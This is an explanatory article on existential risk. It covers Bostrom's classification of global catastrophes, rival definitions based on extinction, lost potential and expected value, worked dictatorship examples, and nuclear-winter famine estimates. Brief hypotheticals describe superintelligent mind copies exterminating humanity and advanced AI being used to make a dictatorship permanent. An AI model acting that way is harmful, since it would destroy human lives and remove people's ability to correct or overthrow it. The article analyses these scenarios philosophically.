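# Existential risk from new technologies: which dangers are permanent and which are survivable

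## What makes a danger existential?

An existential risk is the chance of an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of the value its future could have had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) and gave it the definition that most later discussion starts from. He wanted to separate these few dangers from the many disasters that are horrible, sometimes worldwide, but leave humanity able to go on. His list of candidates includes nuclear war, engineered viruses, self-replicating machines, badly programmed artificial intelligence and asteroids, but not the two world wars or the Black Death.

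A danger is existential if it could permanently destroy nearly all of humanity's potential, meaning the range of good futures still open to human beings and to whatever succeeds them. A disaster could kill a large part of the world's population without being existential, provided the survivors could in time regain what humanity had before. Most people could also survive an existential disaster, if it left them with no way to recover that potential.

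People use the word "risk" for several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates three of them with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk of smoking (an unwanted event), smoking is itself a health risk (the cause of the event), and the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50% (the probability of the event). Writers on human extinction also mix these senses, calling a nuclear war "an existential risk" in one sentence and writing of "reducing existential risk" in the next. It is clearer to call the event an existential catastrophe and to keep "existential risk" for the chance that it happens. Humanity can then live under an existential risk for decades without suffering the catastrophe, as it may have done since the first nuclear weapons were built in 1945.

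### Scope and intensity

Bostrom classifies dangers by their scope, meaning how large a group they threaten, and their intensity, meaning how badly they would hurt each member. A personal risk threatens an individual, a local risk threatens a larger group such as a country or a people, and a global risk threatens all of humankind and its successors. The intensity can be endurable or terminal. An endurable harm may be enormous, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of living the life they aspire to. These levels of scope and intensity combine into six categories, and Bostrom gives an example for five of them.

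| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | A thief steals your car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |

The X marks existential risk. The personal row helps show what belongs there, because intuitions about it are firmest. Losing a car is a nuisance, but Bostrom counts death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for a person. The prisoner may live to be ninety, but he has lost nearly everything he might otherwise have done. In the local row, the permanent enslavement of a people counts as terminal, as does its annihilation. By the same reasoning, the cell marked X must include more than human extinction.

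So it does. On Bostrom's definition an existential risk is one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." The second half of that sentence corresponds to the life sentence in the personal row, and both of its adverbs are needed. A loss that is drastic but passes away after a century is endurable. So is a loss that lasts for ever but is slight, such as the disappearance of one craft or one species of bird. (Bostrom has revised the wording since, and other writers have proposed rival definitions.)

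The table doesn't show how likely each outcome is. Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension. Other things being equal, a risk is more serious if the outcome has a substantial chance of happening and if human action can make that chance much larger or smaller. An existential risk is therefore not necessarily urgent. For example, Bostrom mentions that empty space might collapse into a lower-energy state in a remote galaxy, and that the front of the collapse might already be on its way to destroy the Earth without warning. The destruction would be global and terminal, but nobody can do anything about it, so the risk gives nobody a reason to change their plans.

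Expected value is the usual way to combine probability with magnitude. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an accident that would kill 5,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and no one dies otherwise, the expected number of deaths is five.

Risk analysts commonly count deaths, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but a count of expected deaths cannot distinguish a global disaster that humanity would survive from one that it would not. A 1% chance of killing all of some eight billion people and the certain death of eighty million both amount to eighty million expected deaths. The certain disaster would be worse than either world war by most estimates, but nearly everyone else would still have a future, whereas the 1% risk could leave no one alive. Whether and how much this difference should affect the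 calculation is an ethical question that depends on how much the lives of later generations count.

### Horrors that fall outside

Bostrom classifies a world war fought with conventional weapons and a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as endurable risks because humanity could eventually recover from them. He calls both extremely horrible, and adds that a global risk can be endurable and still be unacceptable and very serious. The second example is endurable only because the Reich falls after a decade, which leaves traumatised survivors who could begin again. If it could never fall, the risk would be existential. Bostrom likewise considers a worldwide dark age endurable provided that it is transitory.

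Whether a nuclear war would be existential depends on its size. Bostrom thinks an all-out exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union might have had consequences persistent enough to count as global and terminal. A smaller exchange, for instance between India and Pakistan, would not be existential in his view, since it "would not destroy or thwart humankind's potential permanently". He may well be right, but he offers no evidence in that passage, and the classification is only as reliable as the forecast of recovery it depends on. That forecast has to be based on what is known about climate, food supply and the rebuilding of societies, rather than on the definition.

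Bostrom notes that a regional nuclear war would be terminal for the cities most likely to be targeted, as a Nazi-style regime would be for the people and persecuted groups it destroyed. His example of a harm that is both local and terminal is genocide that annihilates a people, as happened to several Indian nations in the Americas. Such an event can be terminal for a people and still endurable for humanity. The destroyed nation cannot recover, but humanity still has other futures open to it, even though it has lost that nation and everything it might have become.

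*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, sharply criticizes this way of sorting atrocities, presenting the threshold as callous and too high to be a useful measure. It particularly objects to Bostrom's description of the worst catastrophes of the past, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter objects partly to the tone, which is hard to defend, but its argument about the definition itself is more interesting. It argues that those who commit genocide want to change the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth, and that such a permanent restriction already looks like a curtailment of humanity's potential. On this argument, it is unclear why genocide should count as merely local.

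A defender of the grid can reply only by appealing to the word "drastically". Each genocide permanently narrows the range of what humanity might have been, but most of that range has so far remained. This reply is coherent, but it makes the boundary a matter of degree, whereas the table suggests a clean division. It also does not address the critics' worry that scholars who define a subject by the survival of the species may neglect what is already known about the destruction of peoples. However, the chapter overstates its case when it objects that an event could qualify only once nobody was left to measure it. That is true of extinction, but the definition also covers permanent tyranny, and people living under it would be there to observe it.

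### The risk that turned out to be impossible

Before the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945, some scientists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would make the air around it so hot that nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough for its nuclei to fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark about the prospect: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. The bottom row of the grid makes the same comparison, between an atrocious tyranny and an outcome from which humanity could not recover.

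The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Electrons in very hot gas radiate energy away quickly, and most of this radiation escapes without heating anything nearby because air is so transparent to it. In a 1946 report quoted by Inside Science, three scientists of the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb) concluded that these losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions." They reached this conclusion even though they made the most dangerous assumption wherever the physics was uncertain. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and rested on few experiments. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, showed that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances.

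In the everyday sense of the word "risk", the 1945 atomic test probably carried no existential risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain but runs no risk, because the snake has no poison. Bostrom takes the opposite view and calls the test the first existential risk made by humans. He argues that a risk exists if the knowledge available at the time leaves some subjective probability of disaster, meaning a degree of belief rather than a property of the bomb. People deciding whether to detonate it can use only the physics known at the time.

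His usage is better for making decisions. It has the odd consequence that a calculation can lower a risk without changing anything else in the world. Edward Teller, one of the physicists who had studied the problem, wrote in a letter of October 1945 that he thought the danger had been greater at the first test, because the scientists' conclusions had then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. (Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so it suited him to contrast past doubt with present certainty.) Under this usage, a risk is still the best estimate that the evidence allows, so an idle fear is not enough to create a risk.

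Bostrom writes that all-out nuclear war is an existential risk if we cannot rule out that it would exterminate humanity. By the same standard, a limited exchange is excluded only if we can confidently rule out permanent damage. Bostrom flatly excludes a war between India and Pakistan without justifying that confidence. It would be more consistent to treat the probability of permanent harm from a regional war as very low, and then ask how low it is.

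### A young category

Bostrom holds that there were probably no significant existential risks in human history before the middle of the twentieth century, except the impact of a very large asteroid or comet. He reports an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across strikes the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and he thinks it would probably have to be between three and ten kilometres across to end human life. Earlier generations could have done nothing about such an impact. Plagues, wars and famines killed vast numbers of people, but people elsewhere or afterwards carried on, and humans had no means of destroying everyone.

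Nuclear weapons changed that. The atmosphere did not burn in 1945, but the two superpowers then spent decades building arsenals that might have permanently ended civilisation if fully used, and informed people thought such a war quite likely. Bostrom cites a report that President Kennedy at one point put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom expected greater dangers from technologies that did not yet exist in 2002, including self-replicating molecular machines and artificial minds far more capable than human ones. Technology dominates his list because it keeps giving people new ways to harm the whole species at once, deliberately or by accident.

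The starting date can be disputed. *Endgame Philosophy* cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the ecosystem collapse, economic crash, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that many others now fear. On this view, treating the present as unprecedented means discarding what those peoples learned about survival. Their history is evidence about how societies live through a collapse, and so about which disasters are recoverable, but it does not refute the claim about 1945, which concerns the whole species.

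The newness of these dangers also makes them harder to manage. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes by suffering them repeatedly and adjusting afterwards. Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* that with an existential catastrophe there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so precautions have to come first and rest on foresight. People can still learn from near misses and smaller accidents, as long as they notice them. Someone also has to pay for the precautions. Safety from extinction is what economists call a public good. A country that pays for some of it protects every other country for free, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

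## How do the main definitions differ?

Philosophers have defined existential catastrophe in four main ways: the extinction of humanity, the loss of its potential, the loss of most of the value its future would actually have contained, and the loss of most of the value that anyone could have expected from that future. A virus that kills everybody next year is an existential catastrophe under all four definitions. But if people survive a disaster and nobody can be sure whether their descendants will recover, the disaster can count as existential under some definitions and not others.

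A world dictatorship is a good test case. Suppose humanity's future would be worth 100 without the dictatorship and 5 if it lasted forever, on an arbitrary scale where immediate extinction is worth 0. If people eventually escaped, the future would still be worth 100, ignoring the misery before the escape on the assumption that those years would be few compared with the years after it. Suppose also that there are three versions of the regime, which differ only in the chance that people will eventually escape: 2%, 50% and 95%.

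### Extinction

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) begins with the simplest definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that "causes the end of existence of our descendants". This definition is easy to understand, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the term "extinction risk" to anyone who means only that.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds even this definition, "the extinction of the human species", too broad. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will reach heat death, a state that can support no life. If people lasted until then, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision today. The definition therefore has to specify *premature* extinction.

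Greaves argues that the definition should not mention *Homo sapiens*, and arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Greaves thinks human extinction would be an especially large loss because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and because no other species on Earth has the intelligence to raise its own living standards or any realistic prospect of settling other worlds. Descendants who had evolved into a different species could still have these traits, and so in principle could conscious machines. If the Earth became uninhabitable after people had built equally good lives on other planets, that would not be a catastrophe under this definition. The survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for losing everything that began on Earth.

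In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) uses two stories to show a problem with each wording. In the first, natural selection slowly turns humans into a wiser and kinder species. A definition tied to *Homo sapiens* would wrongly class this as a disaster. In the second, engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer, and the copies make themselves superintelligent, exterminate humanity and go on to prosper in space. The broader wording would not count this as extinction, because intelligent life from Earth survives. Torres tentatively suggests that the definition should refer to the present population "or any future population that we care about". This handles both stories, but it makes the answer depend on who "we" are and what we value.

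None of the three dictatorships is an existential catastrophe under an extinction definition, whatever the chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord show how odd this is by imagining an inescapable regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano blocks farming for decades and the last people starve. Only the eruption would count as an existential catastrophe, even though the takeover did the worst of the damage by making it certain that something would eventually cause human extinction.

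### Lost potential

Bostrom's 2002 definition covers a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, because it includes a clause about curtailed potential. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes. A *bang* is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct. In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, his term for a condition in which people have used technology to go far beyond present human capacities. In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably decays until almost nothing that people value is left.

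A permanent dictatorship could be either a crunch or a shriek. Bostrom's crunches include a world government that stops technological progress and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. His shrieks include an intolerant world government that controls posthuman technology and allows only a small part of the good that technology could do. The two differ in the level of technology at which the regime becomes permanent, though their subjects might suffer equally.

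In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) reworded the definition. An existential risk is now one that could cause the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could permanently and drastically damage that life's "potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes extinction from the eventual heat death of the universe, and "desirable" makes explicit that losing the potential for evil doesn't count.

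He also replaced the four classes with new ones based on technological maturity, which he defines as levels of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- *Human extinction* is extinction before technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation* means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse and not recover, level off, or go through an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding.
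- *Flawed realization* means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Bostrom's examples include a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience, and a good start that is bound to degenerate because humanity has split into rival factions.
- *Subsequent ruination* means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later, for instance to hostile aliens. Bostrom thinks nobody today can do anything about this except help humanity to reach maturity in good order.

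The regime in the test case counts as a form of stagnation if it blocks technology, and as a flawed realization if it already has mature technology when it takes power or develops it later.

Bostrom observes that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. The scheme is less neutral than this suggests. A peaceful and contented world that kept roughly its present technology until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable would count as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's reason is that mature technology could support astronomical numbers of very long and fulfilling lives, which such a world would never contain. Someone who doesn't regard those missing lives as a loss has no reason to accept the classification. Torres makes a related complaint about the word "potential".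 An anarcho-primitivist, who wants people to return to hunting and gathering, might hold that a crunch would fulfil humanity's potential, and no fact could settle that dispute. Bostrom concedes that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives the shortest definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition covers extinction without naming it, because extinction would end that potential. Ord distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's explanation that the destruction need not be quite complete. There may still be "some remote chance of recovery",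 but most of the potential must be gone, with very little remaining. Ord deliberately leaves vague both the exact threshold and how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Convergence Analysis would have the definition refer to "the vast majority" of that potential, so that nobody takes "destruction" to mean total destruction.

Bostrom's wording is still in general use, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the possible causes of extinction, repeats it almost unchanged. But the wording doesn't make clear whether the dictatorship with a 2% chance of escape is an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that both answers are awkward. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the sort of event that people use it to warn against. If it is one, and humanity then escapes, a supposedly permanent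 loss turns out to have been temporary. Ord's later explanation counts this case as an existential catastrophe because it allows for remote chances of recovery. It excludes the regime with a 95% chance of escape, and probably the one with an even chance, since a 50% chance of full recovery is hardly "very little".

### "Terminal" harms that people survive

Torres also objects to Bostrom's vocabulary. The 2002 grid lists a permanent dictatorship among the terminal harms even though people would survive it, so Torres complains that "terminal" can also mean "endurable". Readers will take the two words for opposites, and dictionaries define "terminal" as coming at the end of something. Torres (2015) makes this complaint in *A New Typology of Risks* about a later version of the grid, from a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković in 2008.

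Bostrom defined "terminal" to cover irreversible crippling as well as death. He therefore counts a permanent dictatorship as terminal, because people can survive it but can't recover from it. This classification is open to question, because he also calls a harm endurable if its victims find ways of coping with the fallout, and people may cope for centuries with a tyranny they cannot end. Still, Torres accepts that Bostrom's definition removes the contradiction in calling a survivable outcome terminal, which leaves only the complaint that the label is misleading. By 2012 Bostrom had changed the label to "crushing".

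Torres would change the grid to reserve "terminal" for death or extinction and to measure how widely a harm spreads separately from how long it lasts. The 2008 version runs from personal through local and global to "transgenerational", which mixes space with time. It has no place for a survivable inherited mutation, which may affect only one person at a time but can pass down a family indefinitely. Torres does not want to restrict existential risk to extinction, because an everlasting global tyranny might rule out worthwhile lives as effectively as annihilation does. Nobody could learn from either outcome and avoid it next time.

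Torres also objects to the word "permanent". If civilisation lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered, Bostrom's definition would not count this as an existential catastrophe, because the loss would not have been permanent. Yet Bostrom himself estimates that the Earth may stay habitable for only about another billion years, so a recovery might come when there was little time left to enjoy it. How much of the future has been lost seems to be what matters.

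### Value lost in fact

Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of the value of the future of humanity". She takes that value to be whatever would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. It therefore includes people's effects on animals, but not the pleasures of aliens who never encounter people. Philosophers call this kind of definition *ex post* because whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how things turn out.

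The same test then applies to all three dictatorships. If people never escape, 95 of the 100 units are lost and the takeover was an existential catastrophe. If they do escape, it wasn't, however hopeless their position once looked. The chance of escape affects only how confident an observer should be, so on the day of the takeover, the probability that it is an existential catastrophe is 98%, 50% or 5%, depending on the dictatorship. Nobody living under the regime could be certain whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe, but officials could still try to reduce the chance of such a takeover, and Greaves considers the definition reasonable.

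Her troubling case is much more ordinary. Someone helps a stranger across the road, and the small delay changes which people meet and when they conceive children, so different people are born. A century later, a descendant of one of these people founds a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger caused the loss of most of the future's value, so it was an existential catastrophe on the *ex post* definition.

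Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not absurd, since accepting it wouldn't lead to bad decisions. No one should spend money on preventing such kindnesses, because leaving the stranger at the kerb is equally likely to lead to disaster in some other unforeseeable way.

A definition could exclude the road-crossing by counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami were part of that disaster. It would then exclude extinction too, because most of what extinction destroys lies in the centuries that would have followed, not in the deaths that make up the event. Greaves suggests instead requiring the causal chain to be reasonably predictable. But if the definition depends on predictability, it seems simpler to define the catastrophe by what people could have expected at the time.

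### Expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeover or any other event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". They use "value" to mean whatever people care about and want in the world, so the definition doesn't commit anyone to a particular ethical theory.

The expected value of the future was 100 before the takeover. If *p* is the chance of escape, the expected value afterwards is 5 × (1 − *p*) + 100 × *p*. The expected loss is the difference, 95 × (1 − *p*), shown in the third column below. The last column concerns a later event, such as the capture of the last rebels, that reduces the chance of escape to zero.

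| Chance of escape | Expected value after the takeover | Loss from the takeover | Loss when escape becomes impossible, as a share of what was left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 6.9 | 93.1% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 52.5 | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 95.25 | 4.75% | 94.8% |

The regime with a 2% chance of escape is an existential catastrophe on any sensible reading of "a large fraction", even if people eventually escape. The regime with a 95% chance of escape is not an existential catastrophe, but it carries an existential risk because there is a 5% chance that it will be permanent. That risk has the same expected loss as a 4.75% chance of immediate extinction.

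Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that a takeover that leaves a slight chance of escape, followed by the loss of that chance, amounts to two existential catastrophes, since each removes most of the expected value that remained. With the numbers used here this is false, as the last column shows. Losing a 2% chance of escape removes only about a quarter of the remaining value, because most of that value came from life under the dictatorship. Their description would be correct if that life were worth less than about 2. If the chance of escape were 50%, the takeover would destroy slightly less than half the expected value and the defeat of the last rebels would destroy nine-tenths of the rest, so only the second event would remove most of what remained.

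"Most expected value" would ordinarily mean more than half, in which case the takeover counts if the chance of escape is below about 47%. Greaves suggests that one might set the fraction at 90%, but says that 50% would also be reasonable. At 90%, the chance of escape must be below about 5%. A regime with a 20% chance of escape destroys 76% of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not under the 90% one. She thinks this vagueness is desirable because the concept itself is vague.

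The result also depends on how bad life under the regime would be. If a permanent dictatorship were worse than extinction, say −10 instead of 5, an even chance of escape would mean an expected loss of 55%, and the takeover would count at the lower threshold. Nobody could measure the value of such a future finely enough to tell −10 from 5. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes Bostrom conceding that the concept is less useful if likely futures "vary continuously" in how good they are instead of being either very good or very bad. But the takeover is a borderline case even though its only two outcomes are a very good future and a very bad one.

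### Whose expectations?

Expected value requires probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective ones in mind. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, the degrees of confidence that the available evidence supports, whether or not anybody has them. She then has to explain how an event can "bring about" a loss of expected value. It can't be that people come to expect less after the event, because extinction would leave nobody to lower their expectations, and people can become pessimistic about the future without an existential catastrophe having occurred.

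Her example of a secret lock-in shows why the choice of method matters. A dictatorship takes over the world and uses advanced AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else reasonably hopes for liberation. Later, convincing proof leaks out. Intuitively, the catastrophe was the takeover, and the leak only revealed it.

Suppose that before the leak, the evidence supports a 10% probability that the regime is permanent, and that people will certainly escape if it isn't. With the values used above, the expected value is then 90.5. One way to assess the leak is to ask what people should believe once they learn of it, which philosophers call conditioning. Such proof would almost never appear unless the regime were permanent, so the probability of permanence rises to nearly 100% and the expected value falls to about 5. On this approach, the leak itself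 looks like an existential catastrophe.

Greaves's alternative, imaging, is based on the difference the event would make. We consider every way the world might be, given the evidence. Where the leak does not happen, we add it, leave everything before it unchanged, and work out what would follow. The leak does not make a weak regime strong, so the dictatorship is still permanent in the same 10% of cases and still falls in the other 90%, where the leaked proof turns out to be misleading. Expected value stays at 90.5, so the leak is not a catastrophe. If we apply imaging to the takeover, using the evidence from before it happened, expected value falls by the loss the takeover could then be expected to cause. Philosophers also use imaging in decision theory, where an act can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it.

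Put as a formula, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)],

where E stands for expected value, E(C) is the value after imaging on C, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is the chosen fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.9. Because the formula compares one loss with another, nothing depends on where the scale has its zero.

The method has trouble with disasters that are already known. If a permanent dictatorship had begun in 2010 and everyone knew it, the evidence in 2023 would already include it, so imaging on it would change nothing. Greaves suggests using the evidence available before the takeover. Another solution is to use the objective chances in large-scale theories of politics and society, where it makes sense to say that the Cuban missile crisis had some definite chance of ending in nuclear war. But it is hard to say which theory, at which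 level of detail, gives the right chances. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities but admits the choice is unclear.

On the definition she prefers, the event must cause "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She restores the word "permanent" to exclude an admittedly unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. The total loss could equal that from extinction, but it is confined to one period, while the dangers people actually worry about reduce the value of the whole future. If "permanent" meant that the loss must never end, the dictatorship with a 2% chance of escape would again be a puzzle. The word has to mean that, judged at the time of the event, expectations are much lower for every later period.

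### Whether potential is just expected value

Greaves argues that a definition in terms of potential, properly understood, is equivalent to one in terms of expected value. If "potential" meant the value of the best future still possible, none of the three dictatorships would reduce it, because an escape that restores a future worth 100 is possible under each of them. Even extinction might not reduce it, since physics allows an extremely improbable quantum fluctuation that puts everyone back. One could count only realistic possibilities, but Greaves notes that this already brings in probabilities, and expected value is the standard way to take them into account.

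One could also define potential as the best future that has at least a 5% chance of happening. The dictatorship with a 2% chance of escape would then destroy 95% of humanity's potential, and the other two would destroy none. But this definition is hard to defend because it treats a 4.9% chance of escape as worthless and a 5.1% chance as complete safety, and that weakness supports Greaves.

She also considers reading "potential" as the value to expect if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This reading fails because many existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, are disasters precisely when nobody expects people to act that well.

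Greaves admits that her case for equivalence is not watertight, and one of Bostrom's remarks shows how the two ideas can differ. He says that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have occurred. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship saved humanity from imminent extinction. Expected value would rise from 0 to 5, so on Greaves's definition the takeover would not be a catastrophe of any kind. Bostrom would still call it an existential catastrophe, though a beneficial one, because he compares the dictatorship with what humanity might have become rather than with what it could expect.

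### Existential hope

An event might also greatly increase the expected value of the future instead of destroying most of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, from J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and call the chance of one *existential hope*. Their best historical example is the origin of life, which may have made the planet's expected future far more valuable. The rise of intelligence may be another, to the extent that it was not inevitable.

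Escape from the dictatorship illustrates the idea. If the chance of escape was 2%, success raises expected value from 6.9 to 100, a gain of more than thirteen times the earlier value. The takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe, and the escape counts as a eucatastrophe that cancels it. If the chance was 95%, success adds only 4.75 to an expected value of 95.25, so escape would be a relief but not a eucatastrophe.

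Increasing existential hope often also means reducing existential risk. Greaves shows that if a good outcome is neither very likely nor very unlikely, making it more probable does both. Cotton-Barratt and Ord regard making the world robustly prepared for whatever comes as work for existential hope. Greaves finds the connection obscure, since preparing for further dangers is a way of reducing existential risk. Existential hope is more distinct from existential risk when prospects have long been poor. A planet where life fails to arise has missed a eucatastrophe, but it would be strange to say that it had been undergoing a catastrophe for billions of years.

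The table sets the cases against the definitions, taking Ord's version of lost potential and Greaves's version of lost expected value.

| Case | Premature extinction | Lost potential | Value lost in fact | Over 50% of expected value lost | Over 90% of expected value lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A virus kills everyone next year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dictatorship, 2% chance of escape | No | Yes | If nobody escapes | Yes | Yes |
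| Dictatorship, 50% chance of escape | No | Probably not | If nobody escapes | No, but only just | No |
| Dictatorship, 95% chance of escape | No | No | If nobody escapes | No | No |
| Helping a stranger leads to a permanent dictatorship | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Proof of a secret lock-in leaks out | No | No | No | No | No |

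## What decides whether humanity recovers from a catastrophe?

Real disasters don't come with a stated chance of recovery, as the dictatorships in the earlier example did. Recovery from a nuclear war or pandemic depends on how many people survive, whether they can feed themselves without modern industry, whether scattered groups last long enough for the population to grow back, and whether their descendants can rebuild advanced technology. Failure at any of these steps could make the loss permanent. There is fairly detailed evidence about famine but very little about the return of industry.

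### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a threat must get through to end the species. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, for example by deflecting an asteroid. Response keeps a catastrophe that has begun from becoming global, as early quarantine may do in an epidemic. Resilience is humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild.

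The probability *p* that a threat causes extinction within some period, say by 2100, is then

p = c × g × e,

where *c* is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it happens, and *e* is the probability that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of causing an outbreak, an outbreak has a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and a global catastrophe of this kind has a 5% chance of ending in extinction. The total is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of the three factors halves the total to one in two thousand.

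People who want to reduce the total should therefore look for the factor that is easiest to halve. A cut of one percentage point matters more when the factor is small. In the example, taking one point off *e* lowers the total risk by 20%, compared with 5% for *g*. A factor close to 100% may be almost impossible to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, hardly anything can keep the damage from becoming global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production instead. With a large enough budget, they would usually strengthen all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out.

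The multiplication is valid even if the layers affect one another, because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities. But a single measure can change more than one factor. For example, travel restrictions might slow both a pandemic and the research that would have made the disease treatable. The simple halving rule does not account for such side effects, as its inventors acknowledge.

Most disasters would not get past the third layer, because people live in many different places. To kill everyone directly, a threat would have to be present everywhere, like a toxin spread through the whole atmosphere, travel with people, like a virus with a long incubation period, or involve someone who hunts down the survivors. A disaster that leaves survivors can still cause extinction if it ruins their environment for long enough or removes an ability they need. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the loss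 of such an ability a capability risk. Their main example is a permanent collapse of civilisation, after which people die centuries later in another disaster that a technologically advanced society could easily have avoided.

The formula covers only extinction, but most definitions of existential catastrophe also include a permanent collapse that people survive. Suppose that a global catastrophe in the example also had a 10% chance of leaving people alive but permanently without industry. This would add 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 to the total, bringing the chance of an existential catastrophe to 0.003. Two-thirds of that risk would come from failed recovery. The result depends heavily on the 10%, which nobody knows how to estimate well.

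### From nuclear war to famine

Nuclear war is the best-studied example of a disaster that could kill most of humanity. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for about a decade. The cooling would be worst in the first few years. Estimates from 2022 combine models of climate, crops and fisheries to calculate how many people would be without food after wars of different sizes.

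| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

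The famine figures are for a world of 6.7 billion people, roughly the population in 2010. They apply if countries stop trading food, give people half of the grain normally fed to livestock, and feed as many people as possible on a bare minimum of 1,911 kilocalories a day. In the largest war, the calories from the world's main crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Wild-caught sea fish cannot make up the difference, because they provide only about half a per cent of humanity's calories.

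The death toll would depend on political decisions as well as the amount of soot. Under the 47-million-tonne scenario, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now used as animal feed, households wasted nothing, and countries shared food equally. Governments are unlikely to do that after a nuclear war. However, the estimates are not a worst case, because they leave out the destroyed roads, fallout and broken supply chains in the countries that fought.

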